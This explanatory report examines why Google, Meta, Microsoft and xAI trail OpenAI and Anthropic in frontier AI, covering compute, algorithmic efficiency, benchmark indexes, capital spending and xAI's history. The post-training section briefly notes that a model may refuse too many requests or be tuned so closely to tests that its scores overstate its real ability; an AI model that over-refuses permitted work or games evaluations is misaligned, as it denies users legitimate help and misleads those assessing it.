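# Why Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have struggled to turn computing power and reach into leading AI

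## What does it take to compete in frontier AI, and what did each company start with?

Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI are American companies that build general-purpose AI models and run some of the world's largest data centers. Google, Meta and Microsoft each had more than a billion users before chatbots became popular. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought it in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. Yet in late 2026 the strongest public models come mostly from two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which began without an audience or their own data centers. A frontier model is one that is as capable, or nearly as capable, as any available at the time. The commercial race to build such models took off in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

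In November 2025, the news site Axios wrote in *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* that competing in the AI race takes massive computing power, access to data and a tolerance for long losses, and that these conditions favor Google, Microsoft and Meta. The list is fair as a set of entry conditions but weaker as a forecast of who wins, because a company that owns the chips still has a lot of work to do before it has paying customers.

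### From chips to a paying user

A company first needs compute, the processing capacity to train, test and run its models. Most of it comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and Nvidia makes most of those. The chips need buildings, cooling and a large supply of electricity, so a new site usually takes a year or more to bring into use after the decision to build it. A company can pay for all this and still run short. Microsoft has "strained to get computing capacity online", wrote Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, and has had to split what it has between its partners and its own models. Chips also age quickly, so a company has to keep buying them to maintain a lead in compute. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived equipment such as processors, up from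 half a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

Researchers then decide how to use the chips. They choose the network design, the mix of data and the training recipe, usually by testing ideas on small models and choosing the ones that seem likely to work at full size. Their goal is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a method yields from a given amount of compute. A company with twice its rival's chips but half its rival's efficiency has no advantage. Data also matters, and companies have unequal access to it. In mid-2025, *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, an essay in Ben Thompson's technology business newsletter Stratechery, rated Google's data the best of any large company. Google has YouTube and years of scanned books, and websites can't block the crawler that feeds its search engine without risking their search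 traffic.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next small piece of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. According to Axios, training a frontier-sized model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025, and the price was heading for $1 billion. A poor choice of design or data may become apparent only after most of the money has been spent, and the company must then decide whether to release a mediocre model or pay for another run.

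After pre-training, a model can continue text, but it may well respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and train it toward the answers people prefer. They also give it problems with checkable results, such as sums or programs that must pass tests, and reinforce the approaches that succeed. Much of a model's skill at long reasoning comes from this stage, as does much of its skill as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A strong pre-trained model can still turn out badly after post-training. It may refuse too many requests, lose track of long tasks, or be tuned so closely to well-known tests that its scores overstate how well it works in practice.

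The company still has to build a product around the model. The product has to be fast, affordable and tolerable to use, and it needs access to the right files. Running the model to answer users, called inference, takes compute for every reply, so a popular product leaves fewer chips for the company's own researchers.

Distribution is the means a company already has of reaching users, such as an operating system, an app or a sales force. It reliably gets people to try a product but is much less reliable at getting them to use it again. Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's technology and added it to its search engine, Bing, in 2023. Two and a half years later, Stratechery judged that Bing had gained little if any ground from it.

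Finally, customers help a company improve its models. Their subscriptions pay for chips, and developers learn what to fix from records of what people ask for and where they give up. Google and Meta can use advertising profits in place of subscription money, but they cannot as easily replace the experience of watching demanding customers use a model all day. It is hard to tell from outside how much that experience improves the next model.

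Some invented numbers help to show what the large companies' advantages are worth. Count six steps before the feedback: compute, research and data, pre-training, post-training, product and distribution. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of doing each one well. Its chance of doing all six well is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Now make compute and distribution certain, which is roughly what great wealth and a billion users can do. Four steps remain, and the chance rises to 0.8 to the fourth power, about 41%. That is a real advantage, and it still leaves failure more likely than success. (The steps are not independent in practice, since a good research team improves several at once. That makes the middle of the chain matter more.)

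### What each company started with

Google had the most complete set of assets. Its researchers published the Transformer in 2017, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and it had been designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, since before then. It also owned the AI lab DeepMind, the leading search engine and Android, the most widely used phone operating system. Stratechery rated its infrastructure the best in the world by a significant margin, with the reservation that reliance on TPUs might cut Google off from tools and improvements developed around Nvidia's chips. Google also had the most to lose. A chatbot that answers a question directly can take the place of a page of search results with advertisements on it, and search still brought in $63.35 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports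 rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

Meta opened its AI research lab in 2013. From 2023 it released the Llama family of open-weight models, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. It could offer an assistant to people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reported that Meta was still adding users across those apps in the third quarter of 2026. However, Meta started without a cloud business, so it could not rent spare chips to outside customers as Google and Microsoft could. In October, thirteen years after the lab opened, Meta (2026) published results in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the newly launched Muse Wonder as "our first frontier model".

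Microsoft instead invested in outside research, putting its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. A series of contracts gave it early access to OpenAI's models, which it could run on Azure, its cloud service, and sell through Windows and Office. In January 2023 Thompson called Microsoft "the best placed of all". By mid-2025 he rated its infrastructure "very good" on Stratechery but listed "none" under models of its own, and named access to leading models as what it might run short of.

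xAI started with no large research lab and no profitable business behind it. What it had was Musk's ability to raise money and build fast. Its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, opened in 2024, about a year after the company's founding, and its chatbot, Grok, reached the public through X, the social network that Musk had bought as Twitter in 2022. X is a much smaller channel than Search, WhatsApp or Office.

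The four companies' capital spending came to about $148 billion in three months, counting only the AI part of SpaceX. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Herrera put Microsoft's spending at $45.2 billion. Meta spent $34.9 billion, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). SpaceX spent $19.6 billion, including spending on rockets and satellites, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). The AI part was $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*. In the table, the full-year estimate for Microsoft comes from 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and the others come from Gerut's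 three articles.

| Company | Compute | Research and models | Distribution | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Own TPU chips, Google Cloud | Transformer, DeepMind, Gemini | Search, Android, YouTube | $51.4 billion | About $200 billion |
| Microsoft | Azure | OpenAI's models by contract; its own came later | Windows, Office | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion |
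| Meta | Own data centers, no cloud business at the start | Research lab from 2013, Llama | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Colossus | Grok, from a team new in 2023 | X | $16.4 billion for AI | About $70 billion for all of SpaceX |

The quarterly figures are not strictly comparable. Microsoft's includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, while Alphabet's covers only cash paid for property and equipment. This difference could affect which of the two ranks higher, but it hardly changes the scale of the spending. More importantly, all of these figures include more than spending on building models, since much of the equipment serves cloud customers, search or advertising.

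The spending took about 40% of Alphabet's revenue in the quarter, 49% of Microsoft's and 54% of Meta's, and SpaceX's AI segment spent more than twice its revenue. Alphabet's spending in the third quarter exceeded the cash its businesses generated by $9.1 billion, and the company issued $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Meta's cash flow after capital spending was also negative, while Microsoft's was still positive. The giants' finances now contrast less with OpenAI's than they did in late 2025, when Axios reported analysts' view that OpenAI might have to borrow while the giants paid out of their cash flow.

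OpenAI and Anthropic are the natural comparison. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Former OpenAI executives and researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Neither had an operating system, a search engine or a social network. They rent compute from large technology companies, so they are not short of it. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's Azure as it grew. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on compute from suppliers that include Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceX, as Herrera reported from its share prospectus. At least $44.9 billion of that goes to Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

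Google, Microsoft and xAI's parent all supply computing power to Anthropic, whose models compete with their own. Google and Microsoft have also invested in it. These supply deals weaken any explanation based on who owns the data centers. A lab with good enough models can get chips by promising future revenue, and the owners have reason to accept because idle chips earn nothing. But if Anthropic's sales fell short, it would still owe the rent, whereas Google could use spare machines for search or rent them to other cloud customers.

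### Capability, product quality and adoption

People who call one of these companies "behind in AI" may mean that it trails in model capability, product quality or adoption. Model capability is what a model can do, compared with other models on the same tasks under the same conditions. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure it imperfectly. Product quality is what a person can get done with the finished tool, which depends on speed, price and design as well as on the model. Adoption is how many people use the tool, how often, and whether they pay.

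These gaps can move separately. In mid-2025, Thompson observed in Stratechery that Google's Gemini models scored very highly on tests, yet their real-world use seemed to lag well behind that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He wondered whether Google had tuned some versions too closely to the tests. If so, some of the apparent weakness in adoption was weak capability that the tests had missed. Adoption has since changed a great deal. In October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, but Xinhua's report of the figure didn't give the period it covers. It may count monthly users, which would make it hard to compare with a rival's weekly users or paying subscribers.

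A coding product can fall behind even when it seems to have good models. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, was early, ran on OpenAI's models and came from the company that owns GitHub, where a large share of the world's programmers keep their code. Stratechery judged that by mid-2025 the startup Cursor and the model developers' own coding tools had surpassed it. Cursor also relied heavily on outside labs' models, so its lead over Copilot probably came more from the product than from the underlying model. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which gave xAI's side of the business a successful coding product that it had not built.

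AI revenue is a poor measure of any of the three gaps. Azure's revenue rose 48% in the third quarter of 2026, to $33.17 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and Google Cloud's doubled to $30.7 billion. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion in a year, and the company credited new cloud contracts ahead of Cursor and Grok. Much of this money comes from renting machines to other AI developers, who need more machines as their own models sell better.

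## How close are their models to the best?

At the end of August 2026, the best models from Google, xAI and Meta were about five or six months behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. All five companies have released stronger models since. Microsoft had no recent model of its own in the comparison. The estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score. Other measures rank the trailing companies in a different order.

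### How Epoch builds the index

A single benchmark is informative only for models of a certain strength. Weak models score close to zero on it, strong ones score close to 100%, and at either end it can't separate one model from another. Epoch AI gets around this by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form the curve is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates both capabilities and difficulties from the results of many models on overlapping sets of tests. A benchmark is rated as difficult if models that do well elsewhere keep failing it.

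Epoch then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, shows why this is better than comparing scores on one test. In late November, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gave the model a score of 156, against a best score of 173. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, it was fairly close to the best result by any model, with 76% against 83%. It was much further behind on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with 27% against 100%, and on the programming test MirrorCode, with 9% against 98%.

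Scores also shift when Epoch adds results and refits the curves. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 in the September 1 data, although the model itself had not changed. The OpenAI model released on September 3, apparently GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 on Epoch's list in mid-September, and by November GPT-6 Astra's score was 169. Subtracting a score read in August from one read in November is therefore risky.

### Turning points into months

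On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record score of 174, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, the 5-point gap between the two models equals a little over four months of progress.

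That figure measures progress and doesn't predict how long a rival will need to catch up. By November 17, Epoch was reporting that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2, which had come out eight days earlier.

The same division works for the other companies if all the scores come from one date. The latest full set that Epoch published with its trend analysis is from September 1, when the record score was 162.5.

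| Company | Best model in the data | Released in 2026 | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
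| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Microsoft | None recent | – | – | – | – |

The intervals for Google, xAI and Meta overlap heavily, so these scores don't show which of the three was ahead. There is stronger evidence that all three trailed the leaders.

Microsoft's newest entry in the data is Phi-4, a small research model from December 2024 that scored 131. Converting that score into months behind the best models would be unfair, because Microsoft has since begun a separate series called MAI, and no MAI model is in the September data. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results, so MAI's absence doesn't mean its models scored poorly, but it is still some evidence that Microsoft trails. *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, noted in August that no Microsoft model appeared in another well-known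 ranking either, although Microsoft had access to OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft can still sell OpenAI's models, so its gap is mainly in what it can build itself.

None of these gaps has been stable. Google held the record with Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days in November and December 2025. It was 1.6 points behind when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and 7.3 behind with its next main release in May. xAI came within 0.6 points of the record with Grok 4 in July 2025, but a model it released in April 2026 was 9.4 points behind. Meta narrowed its gap from 11.6 points with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 to 6 with the first Muse Spark a year later. No model from Meta, xAI or Microsoft has held the record since OpenAI's GPT-4 took it in March 2023.

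Three newer models matter for the position in December but came out too late for the September data: Meta's Muse Wonder, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which became available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). To stay as close to a record of 174 as their makers were in August, they would need scores of about 167 to 169. That would be a gain of more than 11 points in roughly three months, compared with three or four at the usual rate, although refitting may account for some of the difference. A company that had improved only at the usual rate since August would now be about a year behind.

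Converting points into months assumes that the record score rises in a straight line, that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, and that the company behind is following much the same path as the leaders. The result is rough, as a different calculation by Epoch AI shows. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. Epoch likens the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

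Another way to measure the lag is to find when the record first passed each model's score. GPT-5.4 Pro passed Gemini 3.7 Flash's score in March 2026, about five months before Google's model came out. The same method gives lags of about six months for Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2. These figures are close to those in the table, so "about half a year" was a reasonable description of the lag in August, though the table's decimals mean little.

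### A second index changes the order

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the main alternative. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores and does not estimate how hard each test is, so the result depends heavily on which tests the company picks. The current version combines nine tests and gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

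xAI and Meta did better on this index in the summer. Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August. On Epoch's index, the two were 4.9 points apart, or about four months, and their intervals didn't overlap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 then tied with both at 61 in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), which announced that Meta had reached the frontier.

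On September 4, the Artificial Analysis (2026) index ranked Meta third among all developers, followed by SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and then Google. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model on the index, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth. On Epoch's index, a slightly older Flash model had ranked ahead of both Grok and Muse Spark. Anthropic and OpenAI led both indexes, but the order behind them differed.

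Changes in Artificial Analysis' method can also shift a model's score substantially. Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest setting scored 62 in September. On the current version of the index it scores 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Most of that fall probably comes from harder tests, and stronger rivals have since raised the median. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the AI models that grade answers, most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

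AI models also do much of the judging in the current version of the index. In its largest knowledge-work test, which makes up 15% of the index, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare two pieces of work at a time. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to limit how much any one judge can skew the result toward its own company's models. Meta and xAI have no model on the panel, and it is unclear whether that lowers their scores.

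With its new Gemini 4, Google again has one of the strongest public models. In November, OpenAI's new models took second place on the index, according to the news list under Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was probably first. The following day, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon had scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

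### Near-ties can hide large differences at work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI also gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points higher, although they score almost the same on Epoch's own index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the important findings.

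The gap of 17 percentage points comes from one research group's work, and another employer might have found a smaller gap or the opposite order. But the result is a good reason to doubt that models with the same index score are interchangeable. Benchmarks mostly reward answers that a program can check or a grader can mark against a list, and a model's judgment about what is worth reporting is harder to test that way.

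Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a tax benchmark, includes newer models from Meta, xAI and Google. AI agents go through a client's records, look for problems the client may have missed, and prepare the tax work. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading list. Three Claude models came top, with pass rates between 9.2% and 10.8%. The pass rate was 6% for Meta's Muse Wonder, 5% for xAI's Grok 4.7, 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 3.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, another version of Google's model. The differences among the models below Claude are too small to rank them with confidence, and Surge ran Argon at a setting labeled "High" while most of the others ran at "Max". Surge sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still fail at professional work. Still, the results show no sign of a general gap between OpenAI and the newest models from Meta and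 xAI.

A model's performance also depends on the tools around it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, objects that Epoch's index uses simple, standardized setups. In coding tests the model gets a command line, a basic loop and a fixed limit on text, whereas developers train their models to work inside fuller programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Benchmarks run with simple setups implied that models could not yet move an application from one programming language to another, but Bun, a widely used programming tool, had already made such a move, with a million lines of changes. If Interconnects is right, the index understates what the labs with the best coding tools can offer, and their practical lead may be larger than their scores show.

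### What paying customers choose

Businesses and developers who pay for a model have good reason to find out which one suits their work, so their choices would be a useful check on the benchmarks. AI companies have the best figures on those choices but seldom publish them in comparable form. MBI Deep Dives wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were "running circles" in the market for business customers, but gave no market shares. It argued that a newcomer mainly lacks a frontier model, because the rest can follow quickly. Its author invests in stocks and sells the analysis by subscription, but had earlier argued that Alphabet had a deep structural advantage, so this was partly an admission of error.

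A company filing provides firmer but less direct evidence. Accounting rules required Microsoft to disclose that it received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in its 2026 fiscal year, nearly a quarter of Azure's revenue according to the same newsletter. OpenAI probably wouldn't rent so much capacity without heavy demand for its models. But the figure doesn't show how much was spent on training rather than serving customers, or on serving businesses rather than people using ChatGPT at home.

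Meta's pricing also suggests limited demand for its coding model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta offered the model almost free to developers who agreed to share their data, which it would have less need to do if many developers were willing to pay full price. However, Meta may value the data more than the fees.

Customers also consider price, so they don't always choose the highest-scoring model. In September, Artificial Analysis found that four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI, had models that no rival beat on both capability and cost per task. Google and xAI did not. Meta could therefore win some customers on value even while its best model was months behind.

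### Launch charts and unreleased models

When developers announce a new model, they choose which benchmark results to publish and can leave out the tests that went badly. They also choose which models to compare it with. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that OpenAI has improved, but not how Astra compares with Anthropic's or Google's models.

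How far ahead a model looks depends on which models it is compared with. In figures collected by MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks at a command line. That is 21 points above GPT-5.6 Sol but only 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1, so a chart that left out Claude Fable 5.1 would make GPT-6 Astra's lead look much larger.

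Test conditions can also differ within a single chart. MindStudio points out that OpenAI showed a 99.9% result for GPT-6 Astra on a reasoning test from the ARC Prize, using an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The older models in the chart were tested under less favorable conditions. Using the adapter may well be closer to how people use the product, but part of the improvement then comes from the change in the test. A developer can also submit a different version of a model from the one it releases, as critics complained Meta did with Llama 4 on a popular leaderboard in 2025.

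Epoch's index reduces these problems. Epoch runs many tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish bad results along with good ones. But Epoch still uses some scores from developers, and it acknowledges that tuning a model to particular benchmarks can inflate its place on the index.

All these measures also leave out models that the public can't use, and the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. Meta's higher score in September, 62 instead of 61, came from a version that only its partners could try. Google ranked tenth that month with Flash, its line of faster and cheaper models, because Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship it had expected to release in June, was still in testing. Google's researchers may have been closer to the frontier than its public ranking suggested.

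## Why has computing power not been enough, at xAI and elsewhere?

One reason is that the labs had less computing power than their parent companies' totals suggest. At the end of 2025, Google owned about three times as much AI computing power as OpenAI rented, but it is unclear whether Google's own AI lab had more to work with than OpenAI did. The other reason is how much the labs got out of their chips. xAI is the best test of this because it had no large cloud business to supply when it started, and it built its first data center unusually fast. It still fell behind, and by late 2026 its parent, SpaceX, was making more than half its money by renting computing power to rival labs.

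### Who gets the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which express different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s based on how many operations they can perform per second. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures for individual companies are rougher than Epoch's usual data.

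| Company | Whole company, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Its frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million owned, some 4 million running | Probably a little under half |
| Meta | About 2.3 million owned | Probably less than OpenAI |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million, rented | The same |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more, rented | The same |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | The same |

Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to Google Cloud, which runs Gemini for businesses and rents out chips. DeepMind shares the other half with the systems that choose videos and advertisements. Epoch guesses that DeepMind gets slightly less than half of Google's total. That would be a little under 2 million H100-equivalents, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether this is more than OpenAI's 1.7 million.

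Even Google runs short of computing power. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for the use of roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026).

At Meta, frontier AI competes with the feed for computing power. The software that picks what people see on Instagram is a large AI model, and outside estimates suggest that Meta split its computing power about evenly between such systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. Meta has credited AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Moving chips from the feed to the research lab therefore means giving up advertising money now for a model that may not turn out well. Meta did shift toward frontier AI in late 2025 and began renting more capacity, but Epoch AI thinks its lab still had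 less computing power than OpenAI at the end of the year. Epoch gives no figure for Microsoft's own model-building, which it considers less mature than Google's or Meta's.

A lab also has to divide its own share of computing power. Some chips answer users' requests, and others run experiments, most of which never lead to a product. Post-training and failed runs take up more. Labs seldom publish the split, though in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed it as one of three measures for tracking that pace.

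The computing power left for training a new model can be a small part of a company's total. xAI said it trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). If it used 50,000 chips, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, they would represent about a fifth of the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025.

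### What out-of-date methods cost

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years.

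In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the number includes post-training, citing a clarification on social media. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, may well have used more.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during real training. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Colossus 1, xAI's first data center, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and would need ten days, if all its chips could work on one run. xAI could therefore do many runs of this size, so a shortage of chips for the final run is unlikely to be why its models trailed most of Anthropic's.

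Better methods can make up for fewer chips because methods improve quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If so, a lab can reach a given level of capability with about a sixth of the compute it would have needed a year earlier.

Suppose one lab has three times as much compute as its rival but uses methods that are *t* years out of date. Its methods are then 6^t times less efficient. The two labs come out level when the two factors are equal:

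6^t = 3, so t = ln 3 / ln 6 = 1.10 / 1.79 ≈ 0.61 years

A delay of about seven months in methods therefore cancels a threefold advantage in compute. That figure depends heavily on how fast methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Ho and others of about threefold a year, and at that rate it would take a full year's delay to cancel the same advantage.

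| Advantage in compute | Delay that cancels it, if efficiency grows threefold a year | Delay that cancels it, if efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 months | 5 months |
| Threefold | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 25 months | 15 months |

The calculation assumes that both labs put the same share of their compute into training and have equally good data. It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale, although some methods only help in very large runs. It treats the delay as fixed, but researchers change jobs and publish papers, so a rich lab can often learn a rival's method without having to discover it.

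A good reply to the whole argument is that compute also helps labs find better methods. A lab with more chips can test more ideas, or test them in larger runs whose results are more likely to hold at full size. *My picture of the present in AI* counts compute for experiments as an input to algorithmic progress, and estimates that such progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of all progress in AI. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On this view, the lab with three times the chips shouldn't be seven months behind.

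Extra experiments can help, but only if researchers have promising ideas to test and chips free to test them on. Returns also diminish, because a sensible team tries its best ideas first.

Comparisons with the leading labs don't settle whether xAI is behind because it has less compute. OpenAI had about 2.6 times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly six months of progress in methods at the sixfold yearly rate. In August 2026 xAI was five or six months behind on Epoch's index. The match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern. Its data centers had about 70% of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025, and its cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet its models were as good.

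An early lead in chips also shrinks quickly. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is about three times xAI's total computing power at the end of 2025.

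### xAI's fast start and its slide

Musk started xAI with eleven co-founders, and the company released the first Grok in November 2023. xAI says it had the first 100,000 GPUs running at Colossus, its data center in a former appliance factory, after 122 days, and doubled the number in another 92. That made Colossus one of the largest groups of AI chips on a single site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more computing power in total, with around 400,000 H100-equivalents spread over more sites by the end of 2024.

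The approach worked for a while. xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on Colossus with what it called ten times the compute of earlier leading models. For Grok 4, in July, it greatly expanded post-training on problems with checkable answers. That model came within a point of the record on Epoch's index, two years after xAI was founded. This suggests that compute is useful even without a long research tradition.

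By April 2026, xAI's newest model was more than nine points behind. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who had led much of the engineering, had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm. By mid-February 2026, after Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within days of each other, half of the twelve founders were gone, and more left in March. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in March Musk publicly admitted to mistakes in how xAI had been set up, and said a complete rebuild was under way.

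xAI also changed shape twice. It bought X in March 2025 and took on a struggling advertising business. SpaceX then completed its purchase of xAI in February 2026. In SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the document that a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public, SpaceX explained the purchase largely by its plan to put AI computing on satellites. Its rockets and satellite factories would, it argued, make this cheap and fast. Whatever the merits of that plan, it offered little help with the next Grok.

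The S-1 and later results show what the effort cost. The Decoder took the losses for 2024 and 2025 from the filing, the venture investor Tunguz took the capital spending, and jmaietta took the revenue. *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (The Deep Dive) gives the loss for the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the revenue comes from Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, the loss from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and the capital spending from Fortune (2026). Gerut and EconoTimes cover the third quarter. All the figures include X.

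| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | Loss of $1.56 billion | – |
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | Loss of $6.36 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | – | Loss of $2.47 billion | – |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | Probably a profit | $16.4 billion |

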